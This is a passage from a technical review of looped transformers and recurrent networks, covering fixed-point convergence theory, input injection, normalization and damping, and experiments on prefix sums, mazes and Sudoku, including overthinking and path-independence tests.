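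For almost all weights, the Jacobian J at a fixed point provably has no eigenvalue equal to 1. A small move v away from the fixed point then changes f(z) − z by about (J − I)v, which is not zero, so there is no other fixed point nearby. The fixed points are therefore countable, and finite if normalization confines the state to a bounded region. The input can determine which basin the state starts in, and so which fixed point it reaches, but it cannot move the fixed points. Adding a coda that maps many states to the same output does not change this, because the outputs that stop changing are also isolated.

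Even with only countably many fixed points, a loop could in principle have a separate one for every question, because the possible texts are also countable. The harder problem is learning which start should lead to which fixed point. Labovich shows that when the state converges to an attracting fixed point, the effect of a small change in the input on the final state shrinks exponentially with the number of loops. In the loop 0.5z, changing the start by 1 changes the state after 30 loops by less than a billionth, so gradient descent gets almost no signal about how to change the start.

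Changing the spectral radius does not help. If it is above 1, the state almost never reaches the fixed point. If it is exactly 1, the state converges more slowly than exponentially. As the radius approaches 1, the fixed point becomes very sensitive to the weights. In one dimension, this sensitivity includes the factor 1/(1 − slope), which is 100 at a slope of 0.99.

The result assumes that no exact coincidence occurs among the weights. Labovich checks this assumption for a linear network and argues that it is mild for transformers. The result also describes only what happens after many loops. Ouro, which has no input injection, is trained with four loops, and stopping early is one way to keep the prompt's influence from fading.

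With input injection, the picture changes. If the state converges to a fixed point z⋆ whose spectral radius is below 1, Labovich proves that its sensitivity to the input approaches

dz⋆/dx = (I − J)⁻¹ · (∂f/∂x)

The derivative of the fixed point with respect to the input has the same form as the gradient of a deep equilibrium model, with the input in place of the weights. For the update 0.5z + x, this derivative is 2, so the input's influence does not fade however long the loop runs. The influence of the starting state does fade, so nearby starting states converge to the same fixed point. A loop without input injection cannot have an attracting fixed point that depends smoothly on the input.

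### What normalization adds

Injection makes such fixed points possible, but the loop may still fail to settle. Labovich compares two ways of building injection into a layer. Suppose the state is a single number, g is the slope of the step that mixes the old state with the input, and h is the slope of the layer's update. In external recall, the usual design, the mixture replaces the old state, so the loop's slope is (1 + h) · g. In internal recall, which Labovich introduces, the layer receives the mixture, but its update is added to the old state, so the slope is 1 + h · g.

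If the layer does little early in training, h is near 0. External recall then has slope g, so the state moves toward the fixed point if g is below 1. Internal recall has slope 1, so the state gets no closer. For internal recall to settle, the layer's output has to oppose the state, with h · g between −2 and 0. External recall can also fail to settle when g is large. At g = 2, for example, it settles only if h is between −1.5 and −0.5.

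Outer normalization rescales the state to a standard size after each loop. If the state has grown to ten times that size, rescaling also divides small differences between nearby states by ten. Each outer normalization therefore introduces a factor into the Jacobian, and this factor is small when the layer's output is large. In Labovich's trained Sudoku models, removing these factors from the calculation raised the spectral radius from below 1 to well above 1.

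The case for outer normalization rests partly on a derivation and partly on an observation. The sensitivity theorem holds with or without outer normalization, and it assumes that the loop converges. Labovich also points out that the conditions guarantee attraction only near a fixed point. They don't give the size of its basin, so the actual starting state may lie outside it.

### The linear part of the loop

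A transformer block is hard to analyze as a whole, so Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, split off the part that is easy. They write one loop as

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B x + R(z(t), x)

The matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over, B brings in the input, and R contains attention and the feed-forward network. Dropping R leaves the linearized update

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B x

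which settles from every start, for every input, exactly when the spectral radius of A is below 1.

Earlier designs did not guarantee a spectral radius below 1. Some looped models add x to the state, which makes A the identity matrix, with spectral radius 1. The linear part then keeps growing by x in every loop and reaches 30x after 30 loops. Huginn joins the state and the input into one vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix, so nothing keeps the spectral radius of A below 1. Parcae makes A diagonal and computes each diagonal entry as an exponential of a negative number, so every diagonal entry lies between 0 and 1. A channel (one of the numbers in a token's vector) whose entry is 0.9 settles at ten times what each loop injects into it.

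Prairie and colleagues found that when training of unconstrained models diverged, the models had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while in runs that converged it had stayed below 1. They also compared models at five learning rates. The unconstrained model trained successfully only at the lowest rate, a version with extra normalization at the two lowest, and Parcae at all five.

Bounding A does not determine how much of the question remains in the settled state. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) points out that the carried-over state can have a component along the injected input that can amplify or cancel it. Its remedy removes that component before each injection, so the input enters at the same strength in every loop.

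Blayney and colleagues asked whether a model that learns A freely begins in the stable range. In their setting, A is a D × D block that makes up half of a random matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ. By the circular law, the eigenvalues of a large random D × D matrix fill a disc of radius σ√D, so if σ is below 1/√D, the spectral radius is below 1 with a probability that tends to 1 as D grows. Xavier initialization, a common way to set initial weights, gives a radius of about 0.82, at which the linear part alone would shrink an error about a thousandfold in 35 loops. The result covers only the start of training, so the weights may still leave the stable range later.

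Blayney and colleagues tested the effect of input injection in 12-layer models with random weights, copying the normalization layouts of Huginn, Ouro and ordinary language models converted into looped ones. They ran each layout with and without injection and averaged over five random initializations. None of the models was stable without injection. Adding it made every layout settle except Ouro's, which stayed unstable for reasons they could not explain. They also warn that the linear analysis does not apply to Huginn or Ouro, because both normalize the state itself and so do not fit the equation. The experiment is therefore better evidence for those two designs.

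One of the unstable models looked as if it had converged because Blayney and colleagues measured convergence partly by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The model normalized only the inputs to its layers and had no injection, and its state grew without limit. Each loop's contribution became tiny relative to the state, so the state's direction hardly changed.

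A state can also shrink toward zero without its direction settling. *Rotate the Loop* (2026) studies linear parts that shrink every direction equally while turning the state. Multiplying two numbers by 0.9 and 0.5 in each loop takes (1, 1) to about (0.35, 0.001) after ten loops, so the state shrinks and its direction settles onto the first axis. If each loop instead multiplies both numbers by 0.9 and turns the state through a right angle, the state still shrinks but its direction never settles. This matters when the coda normalizes the state before reading it, because the coda then responds only to direction.

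### Bounded but not settled

Prairie and colleagues dropped R to make the problem solvable. Buehlmaier restored R in a small variant of Parcae and found that much of the guarantee no longer holds.

The state's size is still bounded. Normalization restricts the numbers that enter attention and the feed-forward network, so the block's output can never exceed some constant C, whatever the state. If the carry, the fraction of the old state that the linear part keeps, is at most c < 1, the state's length in the long run cannot exceed C/(1 − c). By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself has at least one fixed point, so the loop has one even without contraction. The argument doesn't show that the loop converges to it.

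Buehlmaier ran loops with random weights for up to 20,000 passes at a carry of 0.9, with 100 initializations at each width (the number of values in a token's vector).

| Width | Settled | Still shrinking | Not settling | Average loops to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 75 | 8 | 17 | 1,200 |
| 64 | 76 | 4 | 20 | 1,700 |
| 128 | 73 | 8 | 19 | 3,300 |
| 256 | 61 | 10 | 29 | 4,800 |

All of these loops have a stable linear part by construction. Between a sixth and a third of them still circulated without settling, though a finite run cannot rule out that they would settle later.

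Even when the loop settles, its linear part alone overestimates how fast. At a carry of 0.3, the linear part would shrink an error a thousandfold in six passes. The whole loop had an average spectral radius of 0.84 among the initializations that settled, which means about 40 passes for the same reduction. Buehlmaier also proves that when every channel has the same carry, the whole loop cannot settle faster than its linear part. Adding the same constant to all the numbers of one token leaves the block's output unchanged, because layer normalization subtracts the average first, so only the carry shrinks that disturbance. A single slow channel is enough to delay the whole loop. With 32 channels at a carry of 0.5, one loop took 168 passes to settle. With one of those channels at 0.99, it took 1,535.

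A stable linear part is not necessary for settling either. Blayney and colleagues call it a necessary condition, which is right for the linearized update but not for the whole loop. In one dimension, the slope of the whole loop is the carry plus the slope of the block. A carry of 1.2 with a block slope of −0.5 gives 0.7, which settles, whereas a carry of 0.5 with a block slope of −2 gives −1.5, which does not. A carry above 1 does remove the limit on how large the state can grow.

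Banach's theorem can prove that a loop settles, but it rarely applies. In every loop with random weights and a uniform carry that Buehlmaier saw settle, the Jacobian's operator norm was above 1 although its spectral radius was below 1. In a toy loop with eight numbers, the theorem guaranteed convergence only up to a gain (the strength of the nonlinear part) of 0.117, but the loop settled up to 0.25 and wandered from 0.30 upwards.

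Attention makes it even harder to prove that the whole loop settles. Banach's theorem needs a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how steep the map can be anywhere, and Hyunjik Kim, George Papamakarios and Andriy Mnih proved in 2021 that standard attention has none when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, if three tokens have the single values 0, R and −R and attention scores are plain products, the first token weights all three equally and its output is 0. Raising its value by a tiny amount ε raises the score of R and lowers that of −R, which moves the output by about (2/3)R² · ε. The token's own value adds another ε/3, so the slope is 1 for R = 1 and 6,667 for R = 100.

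Normalizing the inputs to attention removes the large values, but layer normalization divides by the spread of a token's numbers, so its own slope is large when the spread is small. In one of Buehlmaier's experiments, the slope of the block reached 980 at a spread of 0.004. The small constant usually added in the normalizer keeps the slope finite, but the resulting bound is far too high to show that the loop contracts.

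When a loop circles instead of settling, a simple change can sometimes stop it. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, replace the state with a mixture of the new state and the old one:

z(t+1) = η f(z(t), x) + (1 − η) z(t)

Damping moves the state only a fraction η of the way from z to f(z) at each step, which leaves every fixed point where it was. If f has slope s at a fixed point, the damped loop has slope 1 − η(1 − s) there. The loop 12 − z has slope −1 and alternates between two values, but with η = 0.5 it lands on 6 in one step. If s = −3, any η below 0.5 makes the loop settle. If s is above 1, no amount of damping does. Movahedi and colleagues give the general condition for damping to work, which is that every eigenvalue of the Jacobian must have a real part below 1.

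Damping helps when a loop is meant to reach a fixed point but cycles instead. If the cycling is itself the computation, damping destroys the answer. For example, the loop z → 12 − z, started at 4, alternates between 4 and 8, so its value shows whether it has run an odd or even number of times. The damped version settles at 6, and that information is lost.

A loop that has found the answer can also lose it as it settles. Buehlmaier trained a small model to copy a symbol across a gap of six positions, with attention that could reach only one position back, so the symbol advanced one position per loop. Accuracy was 100% after the eight loops used in training, 89% after nine, 42% after ten and at chance from twelve onwards. The state then settled at a fixed point from which the model's readout could not recover the symbol. This fixed point was more stable than before training, with a spectral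 radius of about 0.72 compared with 0.84. The window of high accuracy was narrow because the model had been trained at a single depth. When Buehlmaier varied the number of loops between 7 and 16 during training, accuracy stayed high across that range and fell outside it.

### Strong pull against variety

Strengthening a loop's contraction, its pull towards the fixed point, makes it settle faster, but Movahedi and colleagues caution that too strong a contraction severely limits what the loop can express. It limits how sharply the answer can change with the question and, separately, how many answers the loop can hold for one question.

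If a loop contracts with factor q, and the block's output changes by at most k for each unit of change in the input, then the fixed point changes by at most k/(1 − q) for each unit. Looping therefore multiplies the block's sensitivity by up to 2 at q = 0.5, 20 at q = 0.95 and 100 at q = 0.99. The settling times at those values, measured as the passes needed to shrink the distance to the fixed point a thousandfold, are 10, 135 and 688. For q close to 1, the settling time is about 6.9 times the largest possible multiplication, so a loop needs proportionally more passes to make sharper distinctions between inputs.

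The loop that computes 1/x without dividing is an example of the tradeoff between settling quickly and being sensitive to the input. Near x = 0.01, with a step size of 0.5, each pass shrinks the error only by a factor of 0.995, so the loop's fixed point can be 200 times as sensitive to x as its block. A loop forced to contract by a factor of 0.5 everywhere would settle in a few passes, but its fixed point could be at most twice as sensitive as its block. Because text comes in discrete tokens, a language model needs only finite steepness between one question and the next, but that steepness may still need to be large, since changing a single digit can change the whole answer.

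The second drawback is that a loop that contracts everywhere always has exactly one fixed point per input, so restarting it from a different state gives the same answer. To be able to settle on either of two answers for the same input, a loop needs at least two attractors, and it must push states apart somewhere between their basins. Adding an input to the earlier example, to make tanh(2z + x), shows how injection affects the number of attractors.

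| Input x | Ends at, from a start of −1 | Ends at, from a start of +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | +0.96 |
| 0.3 | −0.91 | +0.98 |
| 0.6 | +0.99 | +0.99 |

Weak injection shifts both attractors slightly, and the starting state determines which one the loop reaches. Above x ≈ 0.53 the lower attractor disappears, and the input alone determines where the loop settles. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a transformer that keeps every token's vector at length 1. Each loop first moves the state some fraction of the way towards the input. A fixed point then exists even without assuming contraction, and if the fraction is large enough, the fixed point is unique and every starting state leads to it.

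Whether a single attractor is desirable depends on the problem. A Sudoku puzzle has one solution, so a single attractor at that solution would be ideal. Any other attractor could only trap the state at a wrong answer, as happens in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. But if the only attractor is a wrong answer, the model fails from every start, while a model with several attractors may succeed on another try. When a question has many acceptable answers, a loop with a single attractor can reach only one of them unless something else, such as sampling tokens, adds variety.

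A loop with a unique fixed point can still pass through other answers before it settles. At x = 0.6, the loop started from −1 is still negative after eleven passes and turns positive on the twelfth. The step change falls to 0.034 at the fifth pass, in a bottleneck near where the lower attractor disappeared, and then grows again. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, found the same kind of bottleneck in small trained loops. A rule that stopped this loop once the step change fell below 0.035 would return −0.71, although the only fixed point is at +0.99.

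## Training experiments on puzzles and small tasks

The theorems do not establish what training produces. Researchers have studied this mostly on puzzles, because they can set a puzzle's difficulty and check the answer with a program. A small network can also learn one kind of puzzle from scratch, so it is practical to train many versions and compare them.

### Easy problems in training, hard ones in the test

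Many later studies copy an experiment from *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), in which Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues looped a block of four convolutional layers instead of a transformer. Each layer passes information only between immediate neighbors, so one loop carries it at most four positions. The researchers trained the network on easy problems with a fixed number of loops, then ran it for more loops on harder problems. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks of the same depth, whose layers had separate weights.

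The experiments used three tasks. In prefix sums, the network reads a string of bits and outputs, for every position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It trained on 32-bit strings and was tested on 40-bit and 44-bit strings. In the maze task, it marks the shortest path from start to goal. It trained on 9 × 9 grids and was tested on 13 × 13 grids. In chess, it picks the best move in a given position. The training puzzles had difficulty ratings below 1,385, and the test puzzles had higher ratings.

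At ten loops, the looped network solved 31% of the 40-bit strings, compared with 25% for the ordinary network of the same depth. With more loops, the looped networks solved over 90% of the harder strings. No ordinary network solved more than 53% at 40 bits or 27% at 44 bits, although some had 528 layers. A maze network trained with 20 loops solved about half of the larger mazes at 20 loops and more than 70% at 25. Chess improved least, and Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles human players find harder may not require more computation. Extra loops did not help on strings and mazes of the training size.

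Longer strings need more loops partly because information takes more loops to travel from the first bit to the last. But 16 loops are already enough for information to cross 44 bits, and ordinary networks with the same reach failed, so distance doesn't fully explain the need for extra loops.

The network's final layers can decode its state after any loop, which shows its intermediate outputs. On prefix sums, the network became confident in the early bits first. In one maze, the decoded output showed two routes out of the start after the fourth loop and only the correct path after the seventh. On one chess board, the network first gave every square the same confidence. By the fifteenth loop it favored several squares for a rook and also a check with the queen, and in later loops it settled on a single rook move. These examples resemble search, but the decoded outputs don't show whether the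 network compares the options, because any classifier that is unsure spreads its confidence over several.

### Overthinking and two remedies

In the maze example, a few pixels of the correct path flipped again two loops after the network had found it. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) ran such networks for much longer and found that the networks often lost the answer altogether, which they called overthinking. They proposed two remedies, input injection and progressive loss. In progressive loss, the network runs for a random number of loops without learning from them, then is trained to reach the right answer within a random number of further loops, with at most 30 in total. This keeps it from learning a trick that works only at, say, the fifth loop, and gives it practice at repairing half-finished states.

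| Test | Neither remedy | Injection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512-bit strings, after training on 32 bits | 0% | about 97%, in twice as many loops | 97%, in about 200 loops |
| 59 × 59 mazes, after training on 9 × 9 | complete failure | 83% | 97% |

The two remedies together added about four points on chess. The networks that lacked either one declined after about 70 loops. The best maze network solved 74 of 100 201 × 201 mazes. In 20 of the 26 it missed, only one pixel out of 166,464 was wrong. It handled 801 × 801 mazes with 20,000 loops.

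With injection, the step change shrank from loop to loop, and without it, the step change exploded. Bansal and colleagues also disturbed the networks' state. When they set the state to zero after a network had solved a maze, the network solved the maze again. When they swapped in the state from a different maze, the network went back to solving the maze in its input. In these tests, the networks were path-independent.

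A network could solve an 801 × 801 maze without searching, because the generator behind these mazes leaves exactly one route between any two points. A simple local rule finds the path by repeatedly walling up every open cell that has only one open neighbor, except the start and the goal. Each pass shortens every dead end until only the path is left. The rule needs more passes on larger mazes and converges to a fixed point that is the right answer, without ever comparing two routes.

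It is unclear whether the trained networks do anything like this. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) examined networks of this type and found no clear-cut evidence that any had learned an algorithm. It also found that networks whose states sometimes end in an orbit perform as well as those that always reach a fixed point. An orbit doesn't change the answer if every state in it decodes to the same path.

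### Injection and normalization in a one-layer transformer

Labovich ran the easy-to-hard experiment with a single-layer transformer with about a million parameters. Training used progressive loss with up to 30 loops, and testing used 500 loops. A standard solver finishes the sudoku training puzzles with few wrong guesses but makes more on the test puzzles. The hard chess puzzles had ratings between 1,600 and 2,000. For prefix sums, training again used 32 bits and testing used 512.

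The next table gives the percentage of hard problems that each design solved completely. Each figure is an average over ten training runs, using the learning rate and variant that scored best among those Labovich tried. Outer normalization here includes a gated update that mixes the old state with the new one.

| Design | Chess | Sudoku | Prefix sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop without injection or outer normalization | 11.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
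| Loop with outer normalization only | 17.2 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Loop with injection only | 36.8 | 21.3 | 95.6 |
| Loop with both | 41.3 | 34.7 | 99.9 |
| 15 separate layers, no loop | 40.5 | 0.2 | not compared |

Injection matters most, as Labovich's theorems predict. Without it, the best network solved 95% of new 32-bit strings and none of the 512-bit ones. Labovich argues that the basins such a loop learned for 32 tokens don't help with 512.

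Prefix sums are the clearest case of looped networks working beyond the number of loops they trained with. Attention in these networks could span at most four positions per loop, so the last bit of a 512-bit string could not depend on the first before loop 128. The networks trained with at most 30 loops, so what they learned kept working for at least four times as many.

The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker, because the grid gives accuracy after 500 loops and does not show how much the later loops contributed. On chess, a network with 15 separate layers and more than ten times the parameters did as well as the best looped network. On sudoku, the 15-layer network failed almost completely. Even on easy puzzles, it solved at most 4%, against 58% for the best looped network.

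Training was also erratic. One design with injection but no outer normalization averaged 90.0% on prefix sums at one learning rate and 10.0% at a rate about three times higher, with a standard deviation of 31.6 points at both rates. Across ten runs, those figures are possible only if nine runs succeeded and one failed completely at the lower rate, and only one succeeded at the higher rate while the rest failed completely.

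Labovich also checked whether the sudoku loops had settled, using five easier puzzles per network. The most accurate network, which solved 37% of hard puzzles in that run, settled on only two of the five. Another, trained at a higher learning rate, settled on four of the five but solved no hard puzzles. Five puzzles are too few for a precise comparison, but these results don't support the idea that a loop that settles more often also solves more puzzles.

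### Equal accuracy, different dynamics

Kim looked for differences between equally accurate looped transformers on a tiny task. A network with a state of 16 numbers receives a number h as evidence and must classify it as positive or negative. In some episodes the evidence disappears partway, so the network must maintain its answer without it. Kim trained networks with five different shares of such episodes, from 20% to 80%, using three random initializations for each share. All fifteen networks answered every test episode correctly.

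A network that can store either decision normally has two attractors, one for "positive" and one for "negative". Kim tracked the fixed point of the wrong decision while increasing the evidence against it. The loop tanh(2z + x) loses its lower attractor at x ≈ 0.53, and some of the trained networks lose the wrong decision's attractor in the same way. Kim calls the different outcomes phases.

| Phase | The wrong decision's fixed point, as evidence against it grows | A state that starts there |
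|---|---|---|
| Fold | meets an unstable fixed point, and both vanish | creeps away, then switches to the right decision |
| Neimark–Sacker | remains but stops attracting | circles, and switches only when the evidence is clearly stronger |
| Rigid | remains and keeps attracting | stays, at every strength of evidence Kim tried |

At a fold, one eigenvalue of the Jacobian reaches 1. At a Neimark–Sacker transition, a pair of complex eigenvalues reaches absolute value 1, so a small disturbance rotates as it grows and the state spirals out into an orbit. All three kinds of network could score 100%, presumably because no test episode started with the network firmly settled on a wrong decision.

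Initialization largely determined the phase. When evidence vanished in 50% of episodes, ten initializations gave five folds, one Neimark–Sacker network, one rigid network and three networks with a single attractor. Changing this percentage while keeping the initialization fixed altered the phase only twice in the whole sweep. Eight of the ten networks had reached their final phase after 250 training steps, long before the training loss stopped falling.

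The phase determines how much computing a hard problem needs. Near a fold, only one direction of the state matters. Call the position along it u, and let ε be the amount by which the evidence exceeds the level at which the fixed point vanished. One loop is then approximately

u(t+1) = u(t) + gε + b·u(t)²

where g is how strongly the evidence pushes and b is a curvature, both of which Kim computes directly from the trained network. Close to u = 0 the squared term is negligible and only the small push gε moves the state, so it creeps through a bottleneck. Once u is large enough, the squared term takes over and the switch is quick. Treating the loops as continuous time gives the number needed:

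τ = π / (2√(g·b·ε))

With g = b = 1, this is about 16 loops for ε = 0.01 and 157 for ε = 0.0001. A problem four times closer to the threshold takes twice as many loops.

Suppose a set of problems has ε spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and call N* the number of loops that the easiest of them needs. A problem is still unsolved after N loops if its ε is less than (N*/N)² times the maximum. With an even spread, that is also the share of problems left:

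unsolved share = (N*/N)²

| Budget | Share unsolved |
|---|---|
| 2 N* | 25% |
| 10 N* | 1% |
| 20 N* | 0.25% |
| 100 N* | 0.01% |

Kim tested the law on 84,000 problems in seven fold networks. At ten times the reference budget, between 0.70% and 1.10% of the problems were unsolved, compared with the predicted 1%. Under the law, each doubling of the budget solves three quarters of the remaining problems, but a problem still unsolved after N loops needs, on average, another N.

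The Neimark–Sacker network does not follow this law. Its fixed point stops attracting at h = 0.0386, but the state leaves the neighborhood only when h passes about 0.0499. Between these values, the state kept circling throughout Kim's runs, which went up to 250,000 loops. Adding loops does not help in this range. Accuracy alone would not distinguish this network from a fold network.

The law assumes that difficulty is spread smoothly near the threshold. If problems cluster there, the tail is heavier. With a density proportional to ε^(−1/2), for example, ten times the budget would leave 10% unsolved instead of 1%. The networks are also very small, and their training penalized states that keep moving.

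Even so, Kim's result weakens one argument for new reasoning in later loops, which is that harder problems need more loops. Harder problems also need more loops in the fold networks, but the task there is a single comparison with no chain of steps, and the extra loops only reflect how close the evidence lies to a threshold. The argument is stronger when difficulty is measured by the number of dependent steps. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) reports such a case for a network that is not a transformer and that solves sudoku through repeated small adjustments, or sweeps. The number of sweeps it needed to solve a board rose with the length of the board's longest chain of dependent deductions, with a correlation of 0.85. However, a recursive version a tenth of the size solved 80% of boards in the first of its 32 stages and was more accurate at every chain length, so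 the step-by-step pattern comes from the design of the first network and is not inherent to sudoku.

### Solutions that later loops destroy

Input injection does not always prevent overthinking. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a 7-million-parameter successor to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, receives its input in every loop. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) tested it on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles in which an answer counts only if all 81 cells are right. A TRM trained on the same loop schedule as their own model peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers (234 passes through its two-layer block) and had fallen to 58.1% after 1,872 layers (936 passes).

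Li and colleagues decoded TRM's state during the run. In the second half, TRM changed 20.9% of the cells it had right at the halfway point to a wrong digit at least once. After TRM solved a puzzle, the change in its state at each step fell to 3% of the state's size, then rose back to 10% and stayed there. Over the next 36 updates, of 26 layers each, it lost the correct answer to 19.7% of the puzzles it had solved. Li and colleagues call this latent overthinking.

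They blame the rule that each loop passes on only its newest output, however bad it is. Their model, InfiLoop, moves the state part of the way towards each new output z(t):

h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t) · (z(t) − h(t−1))

This is damping, as in the fixed-point models of Movahedi and colleagues, except that the step γ changes from loop to loop:

γ(t) = e(t) / (β · D(t−1) + e(t))

e(t) is the weight that a learned scorer gives the new output, and D is a running total of earlier weights that is multiplied by β in every loop. The trained β is about 0.44. If all outputs receive the same weight, γ settles at 0.56. An output with ten times the usual weight moves the state 93% of the way to that output, and one with a tenth of the usual weight moves it 11%. The model needs to store only the running sums, so memory does not grow with the number of loops.

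γ averaged about 0.40 before a puzzle was solved, jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the solution, and fell to 0.56 within six more updates. Outputs that decoded to a fully correct board scored far higher than those with many wrong cells, although the scorer has no access to the answer key when the model runs. InfiLoop changed 2.4% of its correct cells to wrong ones, compared with 20.9% for TRM, and it lost none of its solved puzzles in the 36 updates after solving them. It also lost none when Li and colleagues added noise of up to 30% of the state's size. In TRM, noise of one part in ten thousand grew to the size of the state within 12 updates.

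Most of InfiLoop's gain over TRM seems to come from damping. After 1,872 layers, a version of InfiLoop without the scorer reached 84.1%, compared with 90.9% for the full model and 58.1% for TRM. TRM does not always decline, though. When Li and colleagues retrained it with its original recipe, it reached 83.65% after 24,960 layers.

InfiLoop's accuracy on a fixed sample of puzzles kept rising with depth.

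| Layers executed | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 936 | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| 1,872 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 3,744 | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| 24,960 | 92.74% | 7.26% |

Accuracy still improves beyond 20,000 layers, as Li and colleagues stress, but the last 21,000 layers added only a third of a percentage point. If the remaining puzzles were just slow in the way Kim's fold networks are, going from 936 layers to 3,744 would have left less than 1% unsolved instead of 7.6%. Most of them probably fail for some other reason. The headline accuracy of 97.9% is for the complete system under its own inference procedure, so it is not comparable with this table.

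A model can get stuck by converging to a wrong grid, a state that *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) calls a spurious attractor. The paper's model scored 74.5% with 8 steps and 97.9% with 128, but the extra steps divide the same path more finely instead of extending it.

### Recursive networks that fail as they grow

TRM also has trouble with size. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad compared it with their Attractor Model, which keeps most of TRM's training procedure but replaces its fixed number of inner loops with a solver that looks for the fixed point. They trained each model on about 1,000 examples of each task. In Maze-Hard, the task is to find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze.

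| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attractor Model | 7 million | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Attractor Model | 27 million | 91.4% | 93.1% |

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad suggest that training for a fixed point acts as a regularizer, a constraint that keeps a large model from overfitting a small data set. This is plausible, but the comparison does not test it. At 7 million parameters, the fixed-point version was clearly worse on both tasks. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model also has 27 million parameters and solved 55.0% of the sudokus and 74.5% of the mazes, so size alone does not make a recursive network fail. A score of exactly zero on both tasks seems more likely to come from a collapsed training run than from a gradual loss of skill, and in Labovich's experiments a higher learning rate was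 enough to cause such collapses.

The way the gradient was computed also mattered more on the puzzles than in language modeling. In language modeling, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could replace the full fixed-point gradient with its first term and perplexity barely changed (34.05 against 33.91). On the puzzles they judged that shortcut too crude and used an approximation that traces the weights' influence through several steps. They cite a TRM experiment in which the one-step shortcut reduced Sudoku-Extreme accuracy from 87.4% to 56.5%.

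The puzzle version also lacks the large network whose first guess made the loop almost unnecessary in the language models. Each round of the solver starts from the previous round's result, so the answer has to come from iteration.

### One correct answer or many

A proper sudoku has one solution, as does a maze without circular routes, so both suit a loop with a single attractor. The success of fixed-point models on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that convergence also suits tasks with many good answers, such as proving a theorem or writing a program.

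In Maze-Hard, a standard benchmark, a puzzle can have several equally short paths, but the answer key lists only one, so a model that finds another is marked wrong. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that this ambiguity can keep a loop from forming a single stable basin, and it adds a set of mazes with unique solutions. These mazes make convergence easier to study, but they leave out the case where a model has to choose between equally short paths.

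*Proximal Targets* (2026) keeps puzzles with several solutions but changes how the network is trained on them. One of its sudokus has only 19 clues and more than 10,000 solutions. Training on a single fixed solution would pull the network away from all the others, including any it was about to complete. Instead, a search program starts from the network's current draft and finds a valid solution, which becomes the target for the next pass. In that example, the program would have changed 54 cells of the first draft, then 21, then 8, then none. From an analysis of a trained network's weights, the paper concludes that the loop converges because its targets are fixed points, not because the map shrinks distances, which allows several answers to one puzzle.

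Puzzles are also unusual because a program can check an answer without knowing the solution. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) found that its model settled on a stable but wrong grid for a few sudokus, and proposed restarting the loop whenever the grid breaks the rules. A language model answering an open question seldom has such rules to check against.

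## Experiments that restart or disturb the loop

A restart experiment keeps a loop's weights and input fixed and changes only its starting state. If the loop has a single attractor for that input, every start ends in the same place, so two starts that settle on different answers prove that at least two attractors exist. Agreement among even a thousand starts is much weaker evidence of a single attractor, because all of them may lie in one large basin. The runs also have to be long enough to settle, since two runs stopped early can be mistaken for two attractors.

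### A score for path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, made this test quantitative. They suspected that a network benefits from additional loops only if it is path-independent, meaning that it settles into the same final state wherever it starts. Gradient descent on a function with a single bowl-shaped minimum is path-independent, and it needs more steps on a harder problem. The result of a weather simulation depends on its starting state, and running it for longer does not improve the forecast for a given day.

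The Asymptotic Alignment score needs at least two inputs, such as mazes A and B. The network first runs on each maze from its usual start, often a state of all zeros. It then runs on A again from the end state for B, and on B from the end state for A. The score is the cosine similarity between the two end states for the same maze, averaged over the mazes, with a maximum of 1. The test is demanding because each swapped start already encodes an answer to the other maze.

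To check whether the score fails to detect bad starts, Anil and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the start that moved the end state furthest from the usual one. They tested 13 × 13 mazes and 64-bit strings, both larger than the training problems.

| Network | Score | Accuracy | Score, worst start found | Accuracy, worst start found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path-dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
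| Mazes, path-independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Prefix sums, path-dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Prefix sums, path-independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The optimizer could not move the path-independent networks away from their fixed points. The path-dependent maze network still reached 87% accuracy from its usual start, so a loop can be right most of the time without being path-independent, as long as its start doesn't change.

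Across networks that differed in depth, learning rate and training method, a higher path-independence score went with higher accuracy on a mixture of familiar and harder problems, if the networks ran for enough loops. Path-dependent networks got worse with more loops even on problems of the training size. Because a third factor could have caused both the higher scores and the higher accuracy, Anil and colleagues retrained twelve prefix-sum networks to change only their path independence. Starting half of the training examples from random noise raised both score and accuracy, as did randomly varying the number of loops. Penalizing end states that agreed lowered both. The penalty may have harmed the networks in other ways, but together the interventions are stronger evidence that path independence improves accuracy than the correlation alone.

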